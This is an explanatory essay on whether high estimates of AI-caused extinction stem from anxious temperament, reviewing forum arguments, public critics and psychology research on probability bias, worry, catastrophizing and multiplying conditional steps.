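# Anxious temperament, inflated estimates of bad outcomes, and the charge against high AI risk estimates

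## The charge that high AI risk estimates come from anxiety

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence estimate the chance that it will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. These AI catastrophe estimates, often called p(doom), vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has given 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%.

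People who disagree about AI risk have often read the same arguments, so observers look for another cause of the disagreement. Clinical and cognitive studies find that anxious and depressed people rate bad outcomes as more likely than other people do. Some critics conclude from this that a high estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe reflects an anxious temperament more than evidence.

The estimates reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post passed 100 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Within the week, people were speculating about what sort of person believes such odds. The suspicion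 that high estimates come from anxiety is older, and its plainest statements come from internet forums where many members worry about AI themselves.

### Who makes the charge

In 2023 a member of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI risk, posted *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect*. It suggested, as a stray thought, that people might draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they differ in how they judge risk of any kind. The author guessed that high concern about AI goes with high anxiety, low trust of strangers and a preference for staying at home, and that low concern goes with little fear, high trust and thrill-seeking. Four people described themselves in response, including the author, who reported high concern, a proneness to anxiety and a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another respondent, whose concern was by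 their own account extremely high compared with the general public's, used to play poker for a living, stayed calm in emergencies and reported "very low neuroticism". The other two fell in between and fitted no pattern. The author presented the profiles only as easy guesses, and answers from four volunteers cannot establish a link or rule one out.

A more detailed version came from a reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried participants together to find out why they disagreed. The reader commented that personality might be the answer, and argued by elimination. The two groups' predictions up to 2030 differed too little to explain the gap in their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, and eight weeks of discussion had barely changed those estimates. The commenter concluded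 that the cause had to be stable and had to affect the distant question much more than the near ones. The commenter also argued that extinction by 2100 is so abstract that people answer from a general sense of whether bizarre and horrible things are common or rare. Two of the "Big Five", the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, could supply that sense. Neuroticism, or proneness to negative emotion, would make the world seem dangerous, and openness would make strange ideas easier to entertain. The commenter had no personality scores and asked for someone to collect them. Without them the elimination is weak, because a person's profession, philosophical views and friends are also stable over eight weeks.

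In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, another commenter asked readers to picture two worlds, one in which humanity is heading for catastrophe and one in which a community of people is subconsciously terrified, projects the terror onto the world and takes its members' agreement as confirmation. The commenter held that even a very compelling argument for doom does little to help people work out which world they live in. The commenter did not assert that the community was in the second world, and compared the situation to a panic attack in a burning building, where both the panic and the fire are real. Someone else in the thread proposed giving worried people a standard mood questionnaire or tracking their heart rates, to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in it.

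*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay on the same forum, shows none of that caution. It attributes extreme fear of AI to a need for control, a low tolerance for uncertainty, and the fixation on worst cases found in obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder (a condition of persistent worry about many things at once). It also lists paranoia, mania and schizotypal personality as diagnoses. It describes a cycle in which reading about the threat makes it seem more inevitable, which leads sufferers to read more. The essay concludes that "extreme AI apocalypse fears may reveal more about human psychology than about AI itself". It grants that some worries about AI are rational, and that fear of nuclear war was and is justified. But it bases its diagnosis on similarities between what worried people say and what patients say, without measurements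 of anyone who holds the beliefs in question.

Better-known critics mostly stop short of blaming anxiety. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that there were probably many reasons why some people take the odds more seriously than others. She named emotional intelligence, historical perspective and a grasp of the limits of prediction, and added that "differences in appetite for risk seem likely to factor in too", but she did not list anxiety. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer when he complained of "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair*. But he was criticizing the money behind the movement, and he also said that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear.

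Other critics attribute the same beliefs to incentives and surroundings. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", but the causes he lists are science fiction, closed social circles, the appeal of having an audience and AI companies that profit from seeming powerful. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one that the industry itself has imposed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, began his observations on the psychology of AI fearmongering in The Batch (2024) with direct incentives. Any of these pressures could influence a calm person, so critics who cite them are making a different charge from the one about anxiety, even when they use the language of mental illness.

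The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their view of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They respond to the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website: "Dispositionally, we see ourselves neither as optimists nor as pessimists, but as realists". They say they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and at least somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. Self-description is poor evidence about temperament, and a person can be anxious without being a pessimist about technology. The reply is still useful because it conflicts with the claim in the essay on paranoia that many people who fear AI also fear climate change, economic collapse and social decay. If general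 gloom produced the high estimates, the same people should be gloomy about other dangers too, which a researcher could test by asking them.

### What the terms mean

State anxiety is how anxious a person feels at a given moment, such as during turbulence on a flight. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious across situations. Someone high in it worries about the flight for a week beforehand, then about the hotel, then about whether the stove is off at home. Psychologists usually measure both by questionnaire, asking how people feel right now for the state and how they generally feel for the trait. The charge concerns the trait, not temporary anxiety after a week of reading bad news. Neuroticism is broader than trait anxiety, which makes up a large part of it, and also includes quick anger, self-consciousness and a tendency to feel low.

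Anxiety and depression often occur in the same person, but they are distinct. Anxiety is mainly an anticipation of threat, while depression centres on low mood, loss of interest and hopelessness. Suppose two people are waiting for a medical result. The anxious one is tense, keeps checking the phone and imagines getting bad news. The depressed one has little energy or interest and expects nothing good from the coming months, whatever the result. A researcher who measures only one of the two conditions may attribute to it an effect caused by the other.

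Catastrophizing means following a worry through a chain of ever worse consequences and treating the worst as likely or unbearable. A manager writes "can we talk tomorrow?", and by midnight the employee has imagined losing the job, then the flat, then the marriage. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), therapist Justin Matthews described people whose "what-if scenarios" about AI crowd out their friends and family. The report uses the term anticipatory anxiety for this worry about what has yet to happen.

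How likely a person thinks an event is and how bad they think it would be are separate judgments. Two people may both refuse to fly, one because he believes planes crash often, the other because she finds the thought of those last minutes intolerable, even though she knows the chance is far below one in a million. Their behavior looks the same, but only the first overestimates the probability. An estimate of AI catastrophe is only a probability, and someone who puts it at 2% may lose more sleep over it than someone who puts it at 40%. Much of the discussion blurs this distinction. The 2023 LessWrong post asked readers for their "level of AI risk concern", which mixes the two judgments, and the appetite for risk that Véliz mentions affects what people do about a probability at least as much as it affects the probability they state.

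Psychologists use the term "probability bias" for the tendency of people with more anxious or depressive symptoms to rate bad events as more likely, and good events as less likely, than others do. The word "bias" is misleading, because a difference between two groups doesn't show which is more accurate. Finding out requires comparing their stated probabilities with what happens. The match between the two is called calibration. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about twenty of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on five, the forecasts were too high. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which we can't have for extinction.

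Many of the studies that bear on the charge report a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to be heavier, while outdoor temperature and heating bills correlate negatively. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of variation the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25%, 0.3 to 9%, and 0.2 to 4%. Suppose, for illustration, that trait anxiety and AI catastrophe estimates correlated at 0.3 and both followed a bell curve. About sixty of every hundred people with above-average anxiety would then have above-average estimates, compared with fifty if the two were unrelated. A researcher with a large enough sample could easily detect this correlation, but it would be a poor guide to any one person's estimate.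 A critic who calls the estimates more temperament than evidence is therefore claiming that the correlation is large, not just that it exists. Even a large correlation would not establish that anxiety causes high estimates.

### The three claims inside the charge

The charge succeeds only if three things are true, each of which can be true without the others. Anxious people must give higher probabilities to bad events than other people do. This tendency must carry over to AI catastrophe, so that people with high estimates are more anxious than people with low ones. And the effect must make their estimates too high.

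Anxious people might overrate the chance of failing an exam or blushing at a party and still have ordinary views about asteroids, pandemics and AI. Whether estimates of separate dangers share a common source is an open question. *Against a General Factor of Doom*, a November 2022 piece from the research group AI Impacts, proposes asking people disaster-related questions with no obvious connection to each other, such as how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040 and how plants would grow if particles in the upper atmosphere scattered 2% of sunlight. Correlated answers would be evidence that people consult one general sense of doom instead of thinking about each case.

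People with high AI catastrophe estimates may also be more anxious because of those estimates. Someone who concludes, for reasons unrelated to anxiety, that their children may not grow up has a reason to feel anxious. Several critics of AI doom assume that the influence runs in this direction. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport called AI companies' warnings "anxiety bombs" that damage the mental health of tens of millions of people. The therapists who spoke to CBS News said that more of their clients now feel anxious about AI. A survey that measured anxiety and estimates on a single day would find the same correlation whichever came first.

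Estimates can be too high for reasons other than anxiety, as they would be if Hamiel were right about fiction and closed circles. Anxiety can also raise estimates without making them too high. If the true risk is 10%, and calm people say 2% while anxious people say 8%, anxiety has raised the estimates and brought them closer to the truth. One participant in the 2025 LessWrong discussion objected to the two-worlds picture on similar grounds, since terror can be present or absent whether or not catastrophe is coming. Some who reject the warnings also accept this. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* ridicules talk of an AI apocalypse, but gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt because "people having extreme worries is not a sign of being wrong".

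## Patients, students and people with phobias: which events anxious people rate as more likely

For *Cognitive Processes in Anxiety* (1983), Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and people with neither condition to rate how likely various good and bad events were to happen to themselves and to someone else. Both groups of patients rated the bad events as more likely than the healthy group did, but ratings of the good events did not differ significantly. The patients also rated bad events as more likely to happen to themselves than to the other person, while the healthy group made no such distinction.

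People in treatment for anxiety are usually anxious both by disposition and at the time, so comparing them with healthy people can't separate trait anxiety from state anxiety. An examination helps because it raises state anxiety on a date the researcher knows in advance. Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, got complete answers from 57 Oxford undergraduates. Thirty-one expected a major examination, typically eight three-hour papers that alone determined their grades, and 26 had none coming. Everyone answered a month before the examination date and again the day before. Twenty of those who took the examination answered a third time a week after it, before they knew their results.

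The students rated 48 events, half of them good and half bad, on a nine-point scale. The questionnaire paired events about the student with events about another person, such as a "Sam" who was sitting the same examination. Two-thirds of the events concerned the examination, such as an unusually hard paper. The rest concerned other parts of student life, such as accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder.

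Average state anxiety among the candidates rose from 37 to 49 on a scale that runs from 20 to 80, and stayed at about 35 in the other group. As the examination approached, the candidates rated bad events as increasingly likely relative to the other students' ratings. Among those who answered a third time, the ratings fell again after the examination. The rise extended to events unrelated to the examination and to events happening to other people, but it was modest, and in the full group of candidates it was not statistically significant on its own. On the last day, candidates also rated examination mishaps happening to themselves as more likely than unrelated mishaps, which the other students did not. Some of that difference may have little to do with anxiety, since a student about to sit an examination is thinking about it more and knows how the revision has gone.

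Students with high trait anxiety tended to rate bad events as more likely to happen to them, and good events as less likely, whether or not the events concerned the examination and whether or not the students were about to sit one. They rated the other person's chances about the same as calmer students did. This result is more relevant to the charge against high AI risk estimates, because that charge is about temperament. It gives the charge some support by linking a lasting disposition to a wide range of expected misfortunes. But the sample was small, and the differences were not significant when Butler and Mathews compared the averages pair by pair, so their study is better evidence for the pattern than for its size.

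### Feared events and other bad events

*Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia* (Foa, Franklin and colleagues, 1996) found that people who fear most social situations rated bad social events as more likely, and as worse if they happened, than people who are not anxious did. The groups showed no such difference in their ratings of other bad events, which suggests that social phobia does not make people more pessimistic about everything. The participants with social phobia then received cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on anxious thoughts and avoidance. When Foa and her colleagues tested everyone again 14 weeks after the first session, the differences over social events had shrunk. Changes in how bad the patients thought such events would be accounted statistically for their improvement, while changes in how likely they thought them did not. The patients seem to have recovered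 mainly because they came to see embarrassment as less terrible.

Fung, Yip and Alden (2019), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, combined the research on social anxiety and found the same contrast. More socially anxious people rated bad social events as more likely, but not other bad events. Age, gender and country made no difference to this, and other psychological symptoms could not explain it. The work was a conference poster, and its abstract does not report how large the effect was.

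Studies of phobias mostly agree. In 2000 Lars-Göran Öst and Peter Csatlos asked people with and without claustrophobia to imagine being alone in various situations and to estimate, as a percentage, the probability that a particular event would follow. The claustrophobic patients gave higher figures for events connected with their fear. The two groups did not differ on general bad events, such as lightning setting their house on fire, or on good events. But participants who scored higher on a standard anxiety questionnaire tended to give higher figures for general bad events too, which would not be expected if anxiety affected only estimates of feared events.

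Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016), in *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, rewrote the claustrophobia items to describe flights, including one in which the respondent's plane collides with another five minutes after take-off. On average, 60 people with a strong fear of flying rated such events 43% likely, while 55 people with little or no fear rated them 13% likely. For general bad events the averages were 21% and 11%. The gap was about three times as wide for flying, but the researchers had not expected the fearful group to give higher estimates for general events too. They suggested that some of these participants may also have been depressed or more generally anxious, which they had not measured. Women made up 52 of the 60 fearful participants and fewer than half of the others, and many of the fearful participants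 may have come from online forums about fear of flying, where the researchers advertised. The percentages cannot be literal forecasts, because even 13% is far too high for collisions and engine failures.

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have already lived through the kind of event they fear. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, compared 43 such patients with 29 patients who had other anxiety disorders and 35 people who were not in treatment. Participants rated how likely each of 20 events was to happen in the near future, from 0 (not at all likely) to 100 (almost sure). The averages were:

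| Type of event | PTSD | Other anxiety disorders | Non-patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic events, such as a road accident or a mugging | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| Painful life events, such as a friend's death | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| World events, such as a famine in a poor country | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| Daily hassles, such as getting caught in the rain | 41 | 40 | 45 |

Only the difference between PTSD patients and non-patients over traumatic events was statistically significant. The patients' estimates averaged 37 for the type of trauma they had been through themselves, whether accident or violence, and 30 for the other type. White and her colleagues concluded that the effect was specific. The table doesn't support this quite so clearly, because the gap over life events was nearly as wide as the gap over trauma, and with groups this small and answers this varied, the study could easily have missed a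 real difference. The patients may also have had some reason for their fears. The researchers excluded anyone whose trauma had left them in severe continuing danger, but people who have been attacked once may still face a higher risk than their neighbors.

After cognitive therapy, the patients' estimates for accidents and for violence fell from about 34 to about 16 and were no longer distinguishable from those of non-patients. Their estimates for world events also fell, from 42 to 29, although these had not been unusually high before treatment. This suggests that anxiety had been influencing the patients' view of the wider world after all, but people may also give lower answers the second time they see a questionnaire. White and her colleagues did not retest an untreated group, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

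White and her colleagues suggest that the effect starts broad after a trauma and narrows to events related to that trauma as people adjust. They cite an earlier study in which adults with acute stress disorder, a reaction in the first weeks after a trauma, gave raised estimates for physical dangers, social embarrassments and bodily symptoms alike. But nobody had yet followed the same patients through both stages.

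### Meeting the feared thing and being harmed by it

A person afraid of dogs might expect to meet more dogs than other people do, or might expect to meet the usual number but be bitten more often. Many questionnaires do not separate these expectations. Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What’s the Risk?*, measured both in an online survey of 630 people, most of whom they recruited through psychology departments in German-speaking countries. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to come across spiders, snakes and everyday causes of worry, and how likely various bad outcomes were if they did.

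Fear of spiders was almost unrelated to the rated likelihood of coming across one (a correlation of 0.04), and the same was true of snakes (0.07). Fear was strongly related to the expected outcomes of an encounter. Fear of spiders correlated at 0.84 with the rated likelihood of panicking at the sight of one, but people who are afraid of spiders are presumably right that a spider would frighten them. Ratings of the likelihood of physical harm, such as a bite, are a better test of whether fear goes with a more pessimistic view of the world. These ratings correlated at 0.50 with fear of snakes and 0.29 with fear of spiders, on a combined measure made up mostly of questions about snakes.

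Chronic worriers expected to meet more of the everyday troubles they worried about, with a correlation of 0.26, though people who have had more trouble in their lives also have more reason to worry. Unlike people with animal fears, the 101 strongest worriers in Hengen and Alpers's study did not expect significantly more physical harm from spiders or snakes than the other respondents did. Among these respondents, then, a strong tendency to worry did little to raise estimates of a physical danger they did not already worry about.

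Earlier experiments on this distinction have given mixed results. In one, women with a spider phobia overestimated both the chance that a spider was in the room and the harm it would do. In another, people who feared blushing expected to blush more often than others did, but did not expect worse consequences from it.

An AI catastrophe estimate contains both kinds of judgment, because it depends on whether anyone will build a system capable of killing everyone and on what such a system would do. If fear of AI works like fear of snakes, it should have little effect on when people expect powerful AI to arrive and a much larger effect on how they expect its arrival to turn out. A survey about animals is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that researchers looking for an effect of anxiety should ask for the two judgments separately.

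### General pessimism and particular fears

The best evidence that pessimism is general comes from people with no single dominant fear. In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) asked 228 students in Istanbul to rate how likely each of 127 events was to happen to them. The events covered health, crime, money, work, family and embarrassment. Using factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, they found that the 86 bad events formed several clusters, including social misfortune, injury and illness, and incompetence. One general factor was much stronger than the rest, so students who expected one sort of trouble tended to expect other sorts too.

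That factor accounted for only 19% of the variation in the answers, however, so particular fears and circumstances could explain much of the rest. The team used the results to choose 12 bad events for a short questionnaire, and estimates for those 12 correlated at 0.52 with anxiety symptoms and 0.64 with depressive symptoms. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the events partly for how well estimates of them tracked symptoms. Booth and his colleagues warn that their students were relatively healthy, and that patients with social anxiety might distinguish more sharply between social events and other events.

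Both patterns are probably real. The broad one appears when researchers compare more and less anxious people across a whole sample, whether by trait anxiety, as Butler and Mathews did, or by recent anxiety symptoms, as Öst and Csatlos did. The narrow one is clearest when researchers select people with a particular fear and compare their ratings of events related to that fear with their ratings of other events. Many people have both a phobia and a generally anxious disposition. People whom Hengen and Alpers classed as highly afraid of spiders also scored higher than the other respondents on trait anxiety and worry, and they expected worse outcomes from snakes and everyday troubles as well as from spiders. So people with a phobia may be more pessimistic than others in general, and most pessimistic by far about the thing they fear.

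This affects how anyone could test the charge about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they worry less than most people about some other dangers, which is a fair answer to a critic who blames general gloom. It is a weaker answer to a critic who suspects a fear of AI in particular, since someone terrified of flying may be relaxed about spiders. But that second critic is no longer blaming an anxious temperament, and a specific fear of AI may be a result of the high estimate.

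Booth and colleagues cite evidence that probability bias is weaker when people answer in numbers, such as "75% chance of happening", than when they choose among phrases such as "quite likely". Studies that used verbal scales may therefore exaggerate how much anxiety would raise estimates of AI catastrophe, which people usually state as percentages. But the fearful fliers also answered in percentages, and their estimates were still three times as high as the calm fliers'.

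### Oneself, other people and everyone at once

In both their studies, Butler and Mathews found that anxiety mostly affected what people expected for themselves. Children and adolescents answered differently. In *Patterns of Processing Bias for Emotional Information Across Clinical Disorders*, Dalgleish, Taghavi and colleagues studied young people aged 7 to 18 who had generalized anxiety disorder, PTSD, depression or no disorder. Eighty-seven of them rated how likely common misfortunes were, such as a serious illness or a big argument with a best friend, by marking a ten-centimeter line from "definitely won't happen" to "definitely will happen".

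Overall, neither the anxious nor the depressed participants rated bad events as more likely than healthy participants did. Anxious and healthy participants both thought that bad things were more likely to happen to another child than to themselves. In the healthy group, the average ratings were 6.0 for the other child and 4.9 for oneself. Depressed participants rated the two equally likely, at 5.6. Participants with generalized anxiety gave somewhat higher ratings than healthy participants, and those with PTSD gave somewhat lower ones, but with no more than 26 people in any group, differences of that size could be chance. The team had reported similar results before, but this analysis reused much of the same data, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It is unclear whether the contrast with adults comes from age or from the different questionnaires.

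Nearly all of these questions concern misfortunes that can strike one person and spare another, but extinction would kill everyone. A consistent person therefore has to give the anxious student and Sam the same probability of dying in an extinction caused by AI, and anxiety must raise both estimates or neither. Someone who pictures their own children dying may respond as anxious adults do to threats against themselves, while someone who treats extinction as a question about the course of technology may respond more as they would to a question about famine.

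The few results on dangers beyond the respondent's own life are mixed. In the study by White and colleagues, PTSD patients gave nearly the same estimates as non-patients for famines and other world events, and patients with other anxiety disorders gave lower ones, though not significantly so. Mavromoustakos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with and without a flying phobia gave equivalent estimates of how many people die in commercial airline accidents. Evidently, someone can be terrified of their next flight and still have an ordinary view of how dangerous flying is. Both results are evidence against the idea that anxiety raises every estimate of danger. But a distant famine does not threaten the person rating it, and airline deaths are already recorded, so neither question is much like forecasting an event that would kill the respondent and everyone else.

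Research on mood offers the critics more support. As Butler and Mathews recount, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who had just read a detailed newspaper account of one person's death gave higher estimates for every cause of death on a list, including causes unrelated to the story. In an unpublished experiment, 12 volunteers rated all kinds of bad events as more likely while hypnosis made them feel anxious or unhappy. A low mood can therefore raise estimates of dangers unrelated to its cause. But these experiments changed how people felt for only a few minutes, and a lasting disposition may work differently.

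## Chronic worriers: how a bad outcome comes to seem likely

An anxious person may rate a misfortune as more likely because of how they have thought about it, or because they feel anxious when asked. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities by studying chronic worriers. Worriers may find it easier to think of reasons for a bad outcome than reasons against it. They may follow a chain of worries without allowing for the doubt at each step. Or they may treat their own anxiety as evidence of danger. Each habit would show up differently in a person's reasoning, so a critic who suspects that anxiety has raised someone's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe could look for each one.

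Worry overlaps with trait anxiety but isn't the same. Davey, Hampton and colleagues (1992), in *Some Characteristics of Worrying*, asked 105 London undergraduates how much they worried about ten matters, from money and health to world affairs. Worry and trait anxiety correlated at 0.57, so they shared about a third of their variation. Among students with the same level of trait anxiety, those who worried more were more likely to seek information about a stressful problem and to tackle it directly, but also more likely to avoid it or vent their feelings. Among students who worried equally, the more anxious ones were less confident that they could solve problems and analyzed them less. So a person who reads everything about AI risk and thinks about it constantly has some of the habits of a worrier, but may not have an anxious temperament.

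### Reasons for and reasons against

Someone wondering how likely they are to lose their job this year has no table of figures to consult, so they will probably look for reasons it might happen, such as the company having just lost a big customer or the new manager seeming cold. If such reasons come to mind quickly, losing the job seems likely. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "availability heuristic" to this shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily relevant examples or thoughts come to mind. The shortcut works well when likely things are also the easiest to think of, but it misleads people when a thought comes easily for some other reason, such as that they have gone over it every night for a month.

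MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian concluded in *Worry is reasonable* (1991) that this shortcut could explain why chronic worriers expect so many bad things to happen to them. Compared with other people, worriers thought more readily of explanations for why a bad event would happen, and less readily of explanations for why it would not. The paper attributed their pessimism to this difference rather than to a general readiness to think gloomy thoughts. The worrier thinks at once of the lost customer, and only slowly, if at all, of the two colleagues who have just left and whom the company can't easily replace. On this account, worriers judge probability much as everyone else does, but from a lopsided set of reasons.

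The same pattern appears in patients. For *Anxiety, Depression, and Explanation-Based Pessimism for Future Positive and Negative Events* (1997), MacLeod and colleagues recruited 20 anxious patients, 15 depressed patients and 33 other people, about half of them high in trait anxiety and half low. Everyone estimated how likely various good and bad events were and explained why each would or would not happen to them. Compared with the other participants, both patient groups gave more reasons why bad events would happen, relative to reasons why they would not, and fewer why good events would. The groups were small, and because the depressed patients showed the pattern too, it does not by itself indicate anxiety.

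These results also don't show that the reasons produce the estimate. Someone who has expected for years to lose their job has had time to collect reasons, so the estimate may have come first. An experiment could test this by asking some worriers, chosen at random, to list reasons why the event won't happen. If their estimates fell, a lack of such reasons must have been keeping the estimates high. MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian suggested that therapists could use exercises like this to treat worry.

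If worry has inflated someone's estimate of AI catastrophe, they may have trouble thinking of reasons it wouldn't happen. A researcher could ask people with high estimates to explain why AI would cause human extinction and then why it would not, and compare how quickly and fully they answer each question. Sometimes, though, there are few counter-reasons to find. A driver whose brakes have failed on a steep hill will struggle to explain why everything will be fine. People who discuss AI risk at work every day will also have the arguments for it ready however calm they are, so the fair comparison is between anxious and calm people who have spent about the same time on the subject. The test also applies to low estimates, since someone who puts the risk at almost nothing and can't think of any way it might happen has the same problem in reverse.

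### Following a worry step by step

Cognitive therapists sometimes take patients through the consequences they fear, one at a time, to help them see that the worst is unlikely or that they could cope with it. *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts* (Vasey and Borkovec, 1992) adapted this technique to study how worriers think. An interviewer asks what worries someone about an examination, for example. If they answer "I might fail", the interviewer asks what worries them about failing. If they then answer "I'd have to leave the university", the interviewer asks what worries them about that, and so on. Psychologists now call this the catastrophizing interview.

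Vasey and Borkovec had chronic worriers and non-worriers each trace the consequences of two of their own worries, step by step. The worriers produced significantly more steps and felt worse as they went on, while the non-worriers felt the same at the end as at the start. The two groups came up with the same sorts of consequences, with few exceptions, but the worriers rated theirs as significantly more likely. It seems that non-worriers can imagine much the same disasters when asked, but are less inclined to expect them. Which group's estimates were more accurate depends on whether the worries come true.

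Vasey and Borkovec argued that worriers have asked themselves "what if?" so often that they have many answers stored in memory. If so, rehearsal may explain both the long chains and the lopsided reasons. A worrier who has gone from the failed examination to the wasted life many times no longer has to work out how one leads to the other, and that ease may make the whole sequence seem more likely.

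In six later studies, reported in *Catastrophic worrying* (1998), Davey and Levy found that worriers produced longer chains than other people even when they started from something good in their lives or from a made-up worry that was new to them. Chain length therefore reflects persistence at least as much as pessimism. Worriers also tended to bring in their own inadequacy whatever the topic, and their chains about a new worry were more likely to draw on worries they already had. Someone whose thoughts about AI keep returning to their own failings, such as not being clever enough to help or strong enough to protect their children, resembles the worriers in these studies more closely than someone whose argument stays on the technology.

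A person who catastrophizes may exaggerate how bad an event would be rather than how likely it is, which would leave their estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is unchanged. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* (Pike, Serfaty and Robinson, 2021) describes a questionnaire developed across five online studies with 734 participants. Its items all seemed to measure a single tendency, so a high score can't show whether a person is exaggerating severity or likelihood. The studies also found that catastrophizing was separable from anxiety and worry, so a person could catastrophize a good deal without being especially anxious.

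### A chain with numbers

For example, an employee gets a message from their manager asking "can we talk tomorrow?" and by midnight has imagined the end of their marriage. That outcome takes five steps, and each can happen only if the one before it has. The table gives the chance of reaching each step if every step has the same probability once the previous one has happened.

| Step | 50% each | 60% each | 70% each | 80% each |
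|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is about a serious mistake | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| The employee loses the job | 25% | 36% | 49% | 64% |
| The savings run out before a new job turns up | 13% | 22% | 34% | 51% |
| The couple lose the flat | 6% | 13% | 24% | 41% |
| The marriage ends | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% |

At 80%, each step is much more likely than not, yet at least one will probably fail to happen. At 50%, at least one almost certainly will. The other two columns show how a modest exaggeration builds up. A difference between 60% and 70% over whether the savings will last is an ordinary disagreement, but adding ten points at every step more than doubles the chance of reaching the end, from 8% to 17%. Raising each step's probability by a tenth of its value raises the final figure by about 60%.

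An anxious person could therefore reach a much higher estimate than a calm one without saying anything outlandish along the way. If the distant outcome depends on many steps and the near ones on few, this might help to explain why the sceptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study disagreed so little about the years to 2030 and so much about 2100. But small differences compound whether they come from anxiety, expertise or chance. A complacent person who takes ten points off the probability of every step will reach a figure that is too low in the same way.

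Much of this is easy to forget when the ending is vivid. Once the employee is picturing the removal van, they have stopped asking whether they will lose their job and are asking what would follow if they did. "If I lost my job and the savings ran out, we'd probably lose the flat" may be sensible at 80%, but that figure applies only if the first three things have already gone wrong. Tonight, the chance of losing the flat is 41%. An employee who goes to bed believing it is 80% is treating those three things as if they had already happened.

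Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1982 that people judge the likelihood of an outcome partly by how easily they can imagine a course of events leading to it. They called this the simulation heuristic. A detailed story is easier to picture than a bare outcome, even though every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Anxious people may be especially prone to imagining such stories vividly. Yeo, Hong and Riskind (2020), in *Looming Cognitive Style and Its Associations with Anxiety and Depression*, pooled 69 samples and found that people who tend to picture threats as growing and approaching fast also report moderately more anxiety and worry. The pooled results don't show whether this tendency leads people to overlook how each added detail lowers a story's probability.

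Someone making this mistake gives a final estimate that doesn't fit their own figures for the steps. Suppose a person believes that AI will kill everyone if companies build systems far more capable than people, the systems' goals conflict with ours, developers fail to correct them, the systems gain the means to act, and nobody stops them in time. A researcher could ask how likely each step is given the ones before it, and separately how likely the whole sequence is. If the person answers 80% to every step, the whole sequence should come to about 33%, so an answer of 75% would show that they hadn't multiplied. If they answer 33%, their estimate follows from their figures, however alarming it is, and any dispute with them has to be about the steps.

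The question must be about that particular sequence, because most outcomes can come about in more than one way. A marriage, for example, can end without anyone losing a job. If three independent routes to a catastrophe each had a 3% chance, the total would be about 9%, and a person would be right to give that figure even though it exceeds the product for any single route. Multiplication can also give too low an estimate if someone treats the steps as unrelated when one makes the next more likely. Losing a job makes it much more likely that the savings will run out, so the figure for the third step should be the chance among people who have lost their jobs, not among everyone.

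### Long arguments

A long chain of argument is not in itself a symptom of anxiety. Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear power station trace how a stuck valve could lead to overheating and then to a release of radiation, and they would be negligent if they stopped after one step. Nobody has statistics on how often advanced AI causes extinction, so estimating the risk requires breaking it into parts. If each part is a further requirement for the outcome, adding it lowers the estimate. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%, and ten give about 11%.

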